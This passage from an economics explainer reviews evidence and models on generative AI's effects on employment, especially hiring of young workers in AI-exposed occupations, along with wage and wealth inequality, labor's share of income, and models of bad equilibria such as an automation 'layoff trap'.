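| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened in offices. Remote work explains only a little of the gap here. But a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job ads, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Nobody has yet fully explained the disagreement.

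Holding education constant halves the gap, more than any other adjustment does. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, or something other than AI reduced demand for them, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect, and the larger figure is better. A similar gap in occupations that employ few graduates suggests that worse schooling is not the whole explanation.

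Pandemic over-hiring can explain part of the decline but probably not all of it. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise and were complete by November 2022, while the other 17 came afterward. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so the gap isn't just a correction in the tech industry.

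Still, the exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) cite their earlier finding of similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole than in ADP's records. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large national household survey, the difference was 2.2 points and could have been zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent revisions of the survey's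 population weights. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. If young people are finding work at small new companies instead, those jobs won't show up in the sample.

The estimates that compare workers within the same firm have also become less certain. Earlier versions of the study emphasized these estimates, which showed a relative decline of 13% and later 16%. With improved data, they still show a relative decline but depend more on the researchers' choices. The headline figure of 19% does not adjust for what was happening at each firm.

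Government payroll data give the finding some independent support. According to Meng and Chen, a study by Tucker found a 12.4% decline for 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that some trends in Tucker's data may predate ChatGPT. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

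The slowdown in hiring of young people is therefore probably real, though smaller nationally than in the ADP data. AI is a plausible cause of some of it, particularly because the declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks, but the American data cannot show how much AI contributed.

### Studies that find no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at workers of all ages. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first analysis, which tracked the mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. The lab's update of October 14, 2026, reached a similar result. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab found no connection between its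 measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

This agrees with the ADP data, which also show no economy-wide displacement. But an effect could still have gone undetected, and Meng and Chen calculated how large it could be. Surveys suggest that between late 2024 and mid-2026 employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their work hours and saved 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour of use.

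If employers converted every hour saved by AI into fewer workers, an occupation whose workers spend 10% of their time using AI would shrink by about 3.6%. Meng and Chen's version of the Yale comparison cannot rule out a decline of up to about 3.9%, so even this extreme case is compatible with the data. Their calculation assumes that measured exposure is proportional to the time people spend using AI, and they chose some of its details after seeing the results. It gives no evidence that employers did cut jobs this way, but it shows that at such low levels of use, converting all the saved time into job cuts would have eliminated only about 2% of jobs.

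The Danish evidence challenges the AI explanation more seriously because it identifies which employers use the technology. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't.

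On average, adopting chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out any effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported saving a lot of time. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs or hiring any more than other workplaces. If chatbots had caused the decline, one would expect it to be larger where employers encouraged their use.

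Most workers used the time they saved for other tasks. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% had where the employer promoted them. Adopters were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This is roughly how the new tasks in the task model would look at an early stage.

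The Danish results end in December 2024, before employers had AI agents that could carry out long assignments, and the American gap has grown since then. They also compare employers that adopted AI with those that did not, so they cannot show a change that affects both groups equally. For example, a company may stop hiring juniors now because it expects AI to handle their work in two years, even if it has not bought any AI software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the same problem with studies of this type.

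The economist Philippe Aghion and co-authors studied French companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020, and found that their employment and sales grew after adoption, though the effect on jobs depended on what they used AI for. Most of this AI predated chatbots. The companies may also have grown by taking business from competitors, so their growth does not show that total employment rises.

Some firms have clearly replaced labor with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor spending with about three cents of AI spending. Automation that saves this much is the opposite of "so-so" automation, so its productivity effect should be strong. The paper includes the caveat that its results concern individual firms and do not show what happens to total demand for labor.

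### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of lost jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, an organization that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarize its findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, by the report's definition, which is 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report concludes that employers never hired the missing workers.

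The 700,000 is an actual decline, but the 1.5 million depends on the projection. If factors other than AI slowed white-collar job growth by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, they would account for the whole shortfall. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Almost no employer could have cut jobs because of a product that had just come out. AI may still have prolonged the decline.

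The report's evidence on entry-level jobs is closer to the ADP findings. In the year to June 2026, these jobs' share of job ads in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, but their share across the whole economy hardly changed.

### A small effect or an early stage

One reading of this evidence is that AI's effect on employment is small and will remain manageable. Lichtenberg reports Narayanan's view that people are spending less time on the core task of their jobs and more on checking and supervising. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep employees for reasons besides output, including loyalty and having someone to share the blame. He sees almost no progress toward the May 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, and perhaps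 within one.

The other reading is that a large effect has only begun. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect the low-hire, low-fire market to last through 2027 and AI displacement to matter more after that, partly because firms tend to cut routine jobs in recessions. On this view, low layoffs in 2026 are not reassuring, because employers can shrink their workforces for years by hiring more slowly before they need to dismiss anyone.

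If the gap for young workers is mostly due to a weak market for beginners, it should stop growing when hiring recovers, and exposed occupations should share in the recovery. That may soon be testable. In September, the labor economist Berger (2026) reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* growing evidence that the American labor market was regaining momentum. If employers start hiring again but still pass over beginners in exposed occupations, interest rates and general caution will become much weaker explanations.

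If AI is the main cause and keeps improving, the gap should widen and reach older workers. There are hints of this among 26-to-30-year-olds. In the ADP sample that starts in 2021, their employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 7 points relative to the least exposed. In the sample that starts in 2018, it fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance. Workers over 40 show no such decline.

Productivity should eventually differ too. If firms replace many workers at a few percent of the cost, output per hour should grow noticeably faster. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, argues that this has already started, since Axios reports that output in the main white-collar industries kept growing while employment fell. The latest national productivity growth figure, 2.1%, gives that argument little support. But people were using AI for only about one work hour in twenty,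 so weak productivity growth in 2026 is little guide to what would happen if they used it for five in twenty.

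## Inequality once the economy has adjusted

Even after displaced workers have found new jobs or retired, AI can leave incomes either more equal or less equal than before. People often conflate three questions about this: how far apart workers' wages are, how income is divided between labor and capital, and who owns the capital.

An invented economy of ten households shows how the answers can differ. Five earn low wages, five earn high wages, and one of the high earners also owns most of the capital. AI then helps the low earners do better-paid work and makes capital more profitable.

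| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of each low earner | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Wage of each high earner | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ratio of high to low wages | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Main owner's capital income | $210,000 | $360,000 |
| Capital income of each other household | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Labor share | 70% | 62.5% |
| Main owner's share of capital income | 70% | 80% |
| Main owner's share of all income | 31% | 38% |

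Nobody is worse off, and wages are more equal, but the richest household's share of income has grown. An economist who looked only at wages would conclude that inequality had fallen.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

The task model treats automation mainly as a change in how much labor employers need. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, add that automation also changes how many people can do a job. Most jobs mix tasks that need special expertise with tasks that almost anyone can do. If software takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, and competition among them lowers pay.

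Over about 40 years, computers had opposite effects on the wages and numbers of accounting and inventory clerks in the United States. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left people to reconcile complicated accounts. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39%, and their number fell by 32%. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, leaving mostly counting and stocking. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13%, but their number rose by 175%. Together, these changes reduced total pay for accounting clerks by about 5% and more than doubled it for inventory clerks. Which occupation did better therefore depends on whether someone already has the job or is looking for one.

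Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They counted a task as expert if its description used specialized, uncommon words. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and its employment tended to fall. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs.

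Part of the wage effect may come from a change in who does the job. If three clerks earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 and the lowest-paid one leaves, the average rises from $40,000 to $45,000, although nobody got a raise.

Using this account to predict AI's effect on an occupation requires knowing which tasks AI will take over. The same task can also be easy in one job and require expertise in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so proofreading software could help the professor and hurt the assistant.

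### A forecast of narrower wage gaps

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole American labor market. In the model, AI can speed up a task, take it over, or reduce the skill a person needs to do it (simplification). Tasks require five kinds of skill (manual, math, social, technical and verbal) at levels from 1 to 7.

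Althoff and Reichardt used the careers of Americans who were young in 1979 to estimate how much a lack of skill lowers productivity. With everything else equal, a worker who is *g* levels short in one skill produces this fraction of a qualified worker's output:

e^(−0.044 × *g*²).

A worker two levels short of the requirement produces 84% as much as one who meets it, and a worker one level short produces 96%. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the worker who was two levels short becomes 14% more productive (0.96 ÷ 0.84), while a worker who already qualified gains nothing.

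The forecasts use the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios from Karger and colleagues' survey. In the moderate scenario, the ratio of high wages (the 90th percentile) to low wages (the 10th) falls by 24%, for example from 5 to 3.8, and average wages rise by 28%. The ratio falls by 13% in the slow scenario and by 33% in the rapid one. Verbal skills lose the most value. Total pay grows most in building maintenance and construction and shrinks in office and administrative work.

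Simplification narrows the wage gap, which would widen slightly without it. Faster work raises average wages by 22%, and automation adds another 8%. Simplification lowers average wages by about 3%, because people learn less on the job when their tasks are easier.

The large average gain also depends on everyone using AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt used survey data from 2024 to estimate that adopting AI costs 22 to 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. When they include this cost, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. They expect the cost to fall over time, but in the normal-technology scenario it would fall slowly, so the estimate that includes it may be the better guide for many years.

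Althoff and Reichardt had language models estimate how much AI would speed up, automate or simplify each of 19,530 tasks. These estimates agree reasonably well with experiments and human ratings, and job ads since 2022 have required less expertise in the occupations that AI should simplify most. But their economic model doesn't include new tasks, and it covers only wages, not income from capital.

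In many experiments, less skilled workers gain the most from AI, and in Althoff and Reichardt's model this leads to better jobs and higher relative pay for them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data that American employers had been hiring fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, which is a reason for caution. An employer whose beginners become more productive could hire more of them, or could give their work to experienced staff who use AI.

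### How market structure affects wages

Wage gaps also depend on which firms profit from AI, because profitable firms often pay more for the same work. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) models two opposing effects.

Within a firm, AI adds about the same amount to everyone's output. If an expert writes ten pages a day and a novice six, and AI adds four pages to each, the expert's lead shrinks from 67% to 40%. But AI also gives an advantage to firms that own scarce assets, such as data, computing power and well-organized processes. Those firms share some of the extra profit with their staff, so the pay gap between firms grows.

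If AI becomes a commodity that any firm can use without large investments, the equalizing effect is stronger and wage inequality falls. If AI works best for firms with their own data and computing power, the result depends on how much of their profit these firms share with workers. In Chen and Meng's model, inequality then rises if a 10% increase in profits raises pay by more than about 1.7%. Existing estimates of that pay increase range from 0.7% to 2.5%, so inequality could rise or fall.

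Across that range, the effect is small in both directions: the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, changes by between −0.012 and +0.015. Chen and Meng included the model's central estimate of +0.005 among the targets they fitted it to, so that estimate is not evidence that inequality will rise. When they dropped that target, the result was −0.009. They describe their contribution as identifying a mechanism, not as settling whether inequality will rise or fall.

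Chen and Meng's condition compares only wages. If firms share less of their profit with workers, wages become more equal, but owners keep the difference. An outcome that looks equal in wage data could therefore be less equal overall.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, predict wider wage gaps. They divide workers into three groups: those AI can replace, such as translators; those who build AI, such as machine learning engineers; and everyone else. While AI is replacing the translators, their wages fall with the price of the AI that does the same work. The engineers' wages grow faster than GDP, and everyone else's grow in line with it. Training more engineers doesn't narrow the gap in this model, because AI companies hire them to produce more AI. The forecast differs from Althoff and Reichardt's largely because AI in this model never makes a skilled job easier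 for a less skilled worker.

A monopoly seller of AI would charge more and sell less than competing sellers would. Translators' wages would fall less and engineers' wages would rise less, so the wage gap would be narrower. But total output would be lower, and the monopolist would take some of it as profit.

### How automation concentrates wealth

Capital income can widen inequality even if wages converge. Moll and colleagues argue that automation permanently raises the return on wealth. If so, wealth also becomes more unequal, because fortunes grow faster before a business failure or an heir's overspending ends them.

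Suppose fortunes grow by 2% a year, and 4% of owners lose theirs every year. A fortune then takes 35 years to double, and 24% of owners keep theirs that long. In Moll and colleagues' simulation, automation raised the return on wealth by 0.7 percentage points. If owners save all of that, fortunes grow by 2.7% a year and double in 26 years, and 35% of owners keep theirs that long. The proportion who reach eight times their original wealth, which takes three doublings, rises from about 1.4% to 4%. The growth and loss rates are invented, but the example shows how a small rise in returns can make very large fortunes much more common. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses the same logic to model how wealth becomes concentrated.

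One objection is that returns on safe assets, such as government bonds, fell for decades. Moll and colleagues therefore extended their model to treat safe and productive assets separately, and conclude that the returns relevant to their argument did rise. They attribute only part of the increase in income and wealth inequality to automation.

### Labor's share in 2026

The American labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure is preliminary and covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The Bureau plans to publish a revision on December 8. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reported 52.8% for the second quarter, but the government has since revised the underlying data, so the two figures don't show a recovery.

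Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a different official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. It is lower than the Bureau's labor share partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. The Bureau includes an estimate of those earnings, but nobody can measure them exactly. The economist Jared Bernstein points out in a newsletter post, *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, that a business owner's income could count as either wages or profit.

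The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that some of the remaining income goes to replacing worn-out equipment and to taxes, including tariffs, rather than to owners. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods, pays $53 in wages, spends $17 on replacing equipment and pays $8 in taxes. The owners get $22, so workers receive 53% of sales but 71% of the $75 that workers and owners take home. The Tax Foundation finds that labor's share is within its historical range by this kind of measure. Subtracting replacement costs could become more important with AI, because chips become obsolete faster than buildings.

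Much of the decline came before generative AI. S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from markups, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs. The Bureau's figure excludes owner-occupied housing, but higher markups would lower it.

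The past year's decline in the labor share, to a record low, could also have happened without an AI boom. Productivity grew by 2.1%, close to its average since 1947. Hourly pay rose by 4.5%, so labor costs per unit of output rose by 2.4%. The labor share falls when firms' prices rise faster than those costs, so prices must have risen by more than 2.4%.

AI may still have contributed, but the effect would be hard to detect. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI lowers the labor share by 0.6 points by 2030. That is less than the 0.9-point difference between the Bureau's first published figures for the first two quarters of 2026 (53.7% and 52.8%).

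### Who owns the capital

A falling labor share would matter less for inequality if everyone owned the same amount of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The richest tenth of households hold about 71% of wealth, according to the starting figures in Karger and colleagues' survey. If everyone earns the same rate of return, about $71 of each additional $100 in capital income goes to those households.

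*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that income from AI will be even more concentrated than other capital income. Once a company has built a good model, it can run copies on all the hardware it can get, so the best product may take most of the market.

Chen and Meng cite evidence that AI adoption is concentrated in large firms and that companies investing in AI grow faster, but most of this research concerns AI from before chatbots. In their model, a firm with 10% more data, computing power and similar assets earns about 3% more profit before AI and 7% more with it. AI therefore increases large firms' advantage, but they don't pull away indefinitely, because that would require 10% more assets to raise profit by more than 10%.

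Concentrated profits also don't necessarily lead to concentrated wealth. If millions of people hold a company's shares through pension funds, its profits spread more widely than those of a company owned mostly by its founders. According to ITIF, after-tax corporate profits rose by 113% between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68% for wages and salaries, but this is weak evidence about AI because most of that period came before businesses used generative AI.

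### Who the long-run results leave out

Althoff and Reichardt's figures of 24% and 28% compare the economy before AI with one that has finished adjusting. By then, a bookkeeper who lost income during the transition has retired, so the average includes only people who have spent their whole careers with AI.

Althoff and Reichardt's separate analysis of the transition found that, in the moderate scenario, people already working gain the equivalent of 15 to 45% higher lifetime wages. The gains vary most among older workers, some of whom have skills that lose much of their value. But this result probably understates the harm to people who lose their jobs, because nobody in the model is ever unemployed, and changing occupation costs only the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay, plus any loss from having the wrong skills. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men who lost long-held jobs lost 1.4 years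 of earnings even when unemployment was low.

Chen and Meng compare wages before and after AI without modeling the years in between. Jackson and Kanik model the period in which AI replaces workers, but in their model everyone it displaces finds other work immediately. Moll and colleagues follow wages and wealth over decades, but not the careers of people who lose their jobs.

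## How an economy can settle into a worse equilibrium

An economy can be unequal and still efficient. If AI makes a few owners very rich, economists call the outcome efficient, however unfair it may seem, when no other arrangement would produce gains large enough to compensate everyone who lost from the switch. A bad equilibrium is inefficient because, although nobody can gain by changing their own behavior alone, everyone could be better off if many people changed together and the winners compensated any losers.

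A bad equilibrium does not tend to correct itself, because people may have no reason to act differently even when they understand the problem. A slow transition can also do harm for decades, but it eventually ends. British wages did catch up with productivity, though too late for most handloom weavers. A forecasting error also differs from a bad equilibrium, because people correct it once they notice it. A company that replaces its support staff with a chatbot and loses customers, for example, has a good reason to hire people again.

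### Three ways to get stuck

Externalities can lead to a bad equilibrium. A fishing crew that catches more keeps all the extra revenue, but the smaller stock leaves fewer fish for every boat. Each crew therefore overfishes no matter what the others do, and eventually they all catch less. Promises to fish less don't help much, because each crew gains by breaking them. A limit or a charge on catches can work, but it has to stay in force.

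An economy can also have more than one equilibrium. If the shops in a town take only cash, residents carry cash, and as long as they do, no shop has much reason to buy a card reader. Paying by card would be just as stable once most people did it. A temporary push, such as a year of free card readers, could therefore move the town to cards permanently.

Past investment can lock people in, too. If a city has spent fifty years building highways and distant suburbs, its homes are too spread out to fill buses, so residents drive. They might prefer denser housing and trains, but they would have to rebuild much of the city. Lock-in is a bad equilibrium only if the change would be worth the cost of rebuilding. Otherwise, keeping the current layout is now the best choice, even if the original decision was a mistake.

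### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an externality much like overfishing, in which the shared resource that firms deplete is consumer spending. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the full saving, but when that worker spends less, most of the loss falls on other firms.

In the model, *N* equally large firms each decide what fraction of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves *s* in wages, after paying for the AI. It also costs the whole industry *ℓ* in sales, of which the firm itself bears only *ℓ* ÷ *N*. Each further job is harder to automate, so once a firm has automated a fraction *a* of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs *k* × *a*. The firm stops when that cost has used up its own gain:

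fraction each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ* ÷ *N*) ÷ *k*

fraction that would maximize the firms' joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

gap = *ℓ* × (1 − 1 ÷ *N*) ÷ *k*.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and AI does the same job for $15,000, so *s* is $35,000. Once displaced, the worker replaces 30% of the lost income, or $15,000, and goes without the other $35,000. Half of that would have been spent on the industry's products, so *ℓ* is $17,500. If *k* is $50,000, a firm that has automated a tenth of its jobs pays $5,000 to fit AI into the next one. The dollar amounts are invented, but their proportions come from an illustration in the paper.

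| Number of firms | Sales a firm loses per job it automates | Jobs each firm automates | Jointly best | Gap | Profit gained per original job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,500 | 35.0% | 35% | none | $3,063 |
| 2 | $8,750 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 points | $2,297 |
| 10 | $1,750 | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points | $582 |

With very many firms, the gap approaches 35 points. It is half that size with two firms and nine tenths of it with ten. With ten firms, each automates almost twice as many jobs as would be best for them jointly, and most of the profit from automation disappears. Workers also lose more jobs, so both sides are worse off than they could be. A single firm avoids the problem because it bears the whole loss of sales. This does not justify monopoly, because the model leaves out the higher prices a monopolist would charge.

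The firms in the model foresee all of this. But a firm that held back from automating would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would also give up its own savings. Automating is therefore its best choice whatever the others do, and firms would break any agreement to hold back. A tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes other firms, $15,750 in the ten-firm case, would correct this incentive. A basic income or a tax on profits would not, because neither changes whether automating one more job is profitable.

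### What the trap depends on

The result reverses if displaced workers find better-paid work. If their new jobs pay 20% more, each automated job adds $5,000 to the industry's sales, but the firm that automates it gets only a tenth of that. Ten firms would then automate 71% of jobs, although 80% would be best for them as a group, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

The size of the trap therefore depends on how much of their income displaced workers replace, and assuming they replace only 30% is very pessimistic. With the 25% loss that Davis and von Wachter found in the first year after layoffs outside recessions, the gap for ten firms would be about 11 points instead of 31.5. With the long-run loss of 10%, it would be 4.5 points. Mass displacement could push losses well above those figures, because so many people would be looking for work at once. But the trap becomes a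 lasting bad equilibrium only if incomes don't recover over time; otherwise it is mostly a problem of the transition.

In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Changing this assumption makes little difference. If owners spent half of their profits there, ten firms would still automate about 64% of jobs, and the result is the same if workers own the firms. This is because the last jobs to be automated yield almost no profit. About $47,000 of each $50,000 wage goes toward the AI and the work of integrating it, and the model assumes nobody spends that money in the industry again. That may be realistic for a single industry, but in a whole economy the money is someone's income, such as that of the electricians who wire data centers.

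The assumption about prices matters just as much. Firms in the basic model produce the same amount however much they automate, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Customers as a group therefore get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in dollars. This total counts the firms' lost revenue but not what customers save. They acknowledge that it understates the benefit when AI also raises output. They show that falling wages would make firms less eager to automate but would not close the gap.

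A fall in spending does the most damage when wages and prices adjust slowly, because firms then sell less and lay off more people. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model this for a whole economy in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and raises the output the economy could produce at full employment by 10%. Income shifts from workers, who spend all of it, to wealthy owners, who save much of it. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output falls by 7% and stays there, and workers' total income falls by about 12%. If the central bank instead sets rates to maintain full employment, output eventually rises by the full 10% and workers' income by 4.5%.

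The same automation can therefore lead to a slump or a boom, depending on economic policy. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a long slump, so a permanent slump is unlikely, but Fornaro and Wolf identify two limits to what central banks can do. Early on, full employment may require wages to fall relative to prices, and since employers rarely cut pay, this requires inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may call for an interest rate below zero, which central banks struggle to set. A lasting shortage of demand is most plausible in that case.

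### When expectations decide the outcome

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, present a model with several possible equilibria. It is a search model, in which workers and firms need time to find each other, so some people are always unemployed. AI learns from the people who use it at work and loses ability as errors build up:

yearly growth of AI's capability = 0.632 × share of people employed − 0.462.

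Better AI makes workers more productive, but it also gives firms more opportunities to replace them. When such an opportunity comes up, the firm and the worker renegotiate the wage. The firm replaces the worker if AI alone is worth more than the job is worth to the two of them together. The economy can end up in one of three states:

- **No AI.** AI loses ability faster than it learns, and it fades away.
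- **Some AI.** Firms replace workers until AI has too few people left to learn from, and its progress stops.
- **Unbounded AI.** Firms keep their workers, AI goes on learning from them, and productivity grows without end. Employment is about as high as before AI.

The same economy can settle into either the some-AI or the unbounded-AI state because expectations can fulfill themselves. If firms expect workers' productivity to keep growing quickly, they gain more by keeping workers than by replacing them. AI then has more people to learn from, which makes productivity grow quickly. If firms expect slow growth, they replace workers, so AI learns less and growth is slow. No single firm can change the outcome, because its staff contribute very little to what AI learns.

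Under Wang and Wong's main assumptions, however, only the some-AI state is possible. The unbounded-AI state can exist alongside it if, for example, firms have 95% of the bargaining power over wages rather than half, because they can then cut pay instead of replacing people. The model is therefore better evidence that such a trap could exist than that the economy is in one.

Predicted employment falls from 95% of people at the start to 73% (0.462 ÷ 0.632) when AI's capability stops growing, a loss of 23% of jobs. About half of that loss, 11.5 percentage points, comes in the first five years. Predicted output rises by 49% in five years and 103% in ten.

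None of this fits a gradual scenario, or what has happened so far. The model's output grows by more than 7% a year, over three times the latest rate of American productivity growth. Goldman Sachs forecast a total gain of 7% over a decade, which Wang and Wong mistakenly cite as a check on their own figure of 7.08%, the yearly rate at which output doubles in ten years.

The job losses also depend on a doubtful estimate of how fast AI learns, which Wang and Wong set at 0.001 for each hour of use. They base it on the "learning rate," a standard machine-learning setting that controls how much a model is adjusted at each training step. That setting doesn't measure how fast AI improves when office workers use it. They note that common values run from 0.0001 to 0.01. By their formula, 0.0008 would reduce the job losses from 23% to about 4%, and 0.002 would raise them to more than 60%.

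The model also contains an externality. Each employed worker helps improve AI for everyone, but neither the worker nor the employer gets paid for that. Wang and Wong calculate that the best subsidy for jobs at risk from AI would raise welfare by 26.6% at first and by 52.1% after two decades. The subsidy would encourage firms to create more jobs, though it would not stop them from replacing workers. These gains come largely from AI learning faster, so the estimates are no more reliable than the learning rate used to calculate them.

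### Whether firms build the wrong kind of AI

Daron Acemoglu has argued for years that firms automate too much and invest too little in technology that helps workers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the choice with imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose faults and practice on realistic cases. Both could keep planes flying, but only the diagnostic tool makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

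Acemoglu and colleagues give three reasons why the market would favor the screwdriver tool. Leading firms expect to earn more by automating expertise than by making it more valuable. Many AI researchers regard building machines that surpass people at everything as their field's highest goal. And technology is path-dependent, so earlier investments influence later ones. This could lead to lock-in, where AI companies that have spent years building products, data and business plans around replacing workers find it cheaper to continue, even if a different start would have served everyone better. Acemoglu and colleagues state in the essay that these failures cause systematic underinvestment in AI that helps workers, but in the working-paper version they write only that the failures "may" do so.

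The main objection is that nobody can reliably sort technologies into these two groups in advance. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, warned against making human-like machines the goal of AI research. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one worker's skill often helps many other workers. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and the drivers' earnings fell. But millions of people who could drive but had never learned the streets could now do similar work for companies such as Uber.

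In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a job consists of a task that needs a rare skill and a task that anyone can do, and AI takes over the skilled one. If many people without the skill are available, employment and total wages rise, but the skilled workers lose their advantage. If only skilled workers are available, wages can fall. The effect of the same software therefore depends on who else is looking for work, and an engineer designing it can hardly know that. Something similar happened to the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson describe, whose wages fell while the number of jobs grew substantially.

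Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, adds that schools also spread expertise, and few people would call universal education bad for workers. He argues that anyone who wants to steer technology should first identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels.

This is a fair demand, and economists have partly met it. The layoff trap and the borrowing problem that Beraja and Zorzi analyzed are both unpriced costs of automation. It is harder to show that the market provides too little technology that helps workers. A hospital that works out a new role for nurses who use AI pays for the experiments, and other hospitals can copy the result for free. But competitors can copy automation too, so the argument needs evidence that copying discourages tools that help workers more than it discourages automation. Without that evidence, the case for discouraging some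 automation is stronger than the case for having governments choose which AI tools to promote.

### Recognizing a bad equilibrium from inside

A bad equilibrium is hard to recognize because every decision in it looks sensible and nobody can observe the better alternative. The evidence to look for depends on how the economy reached that equilibrium.

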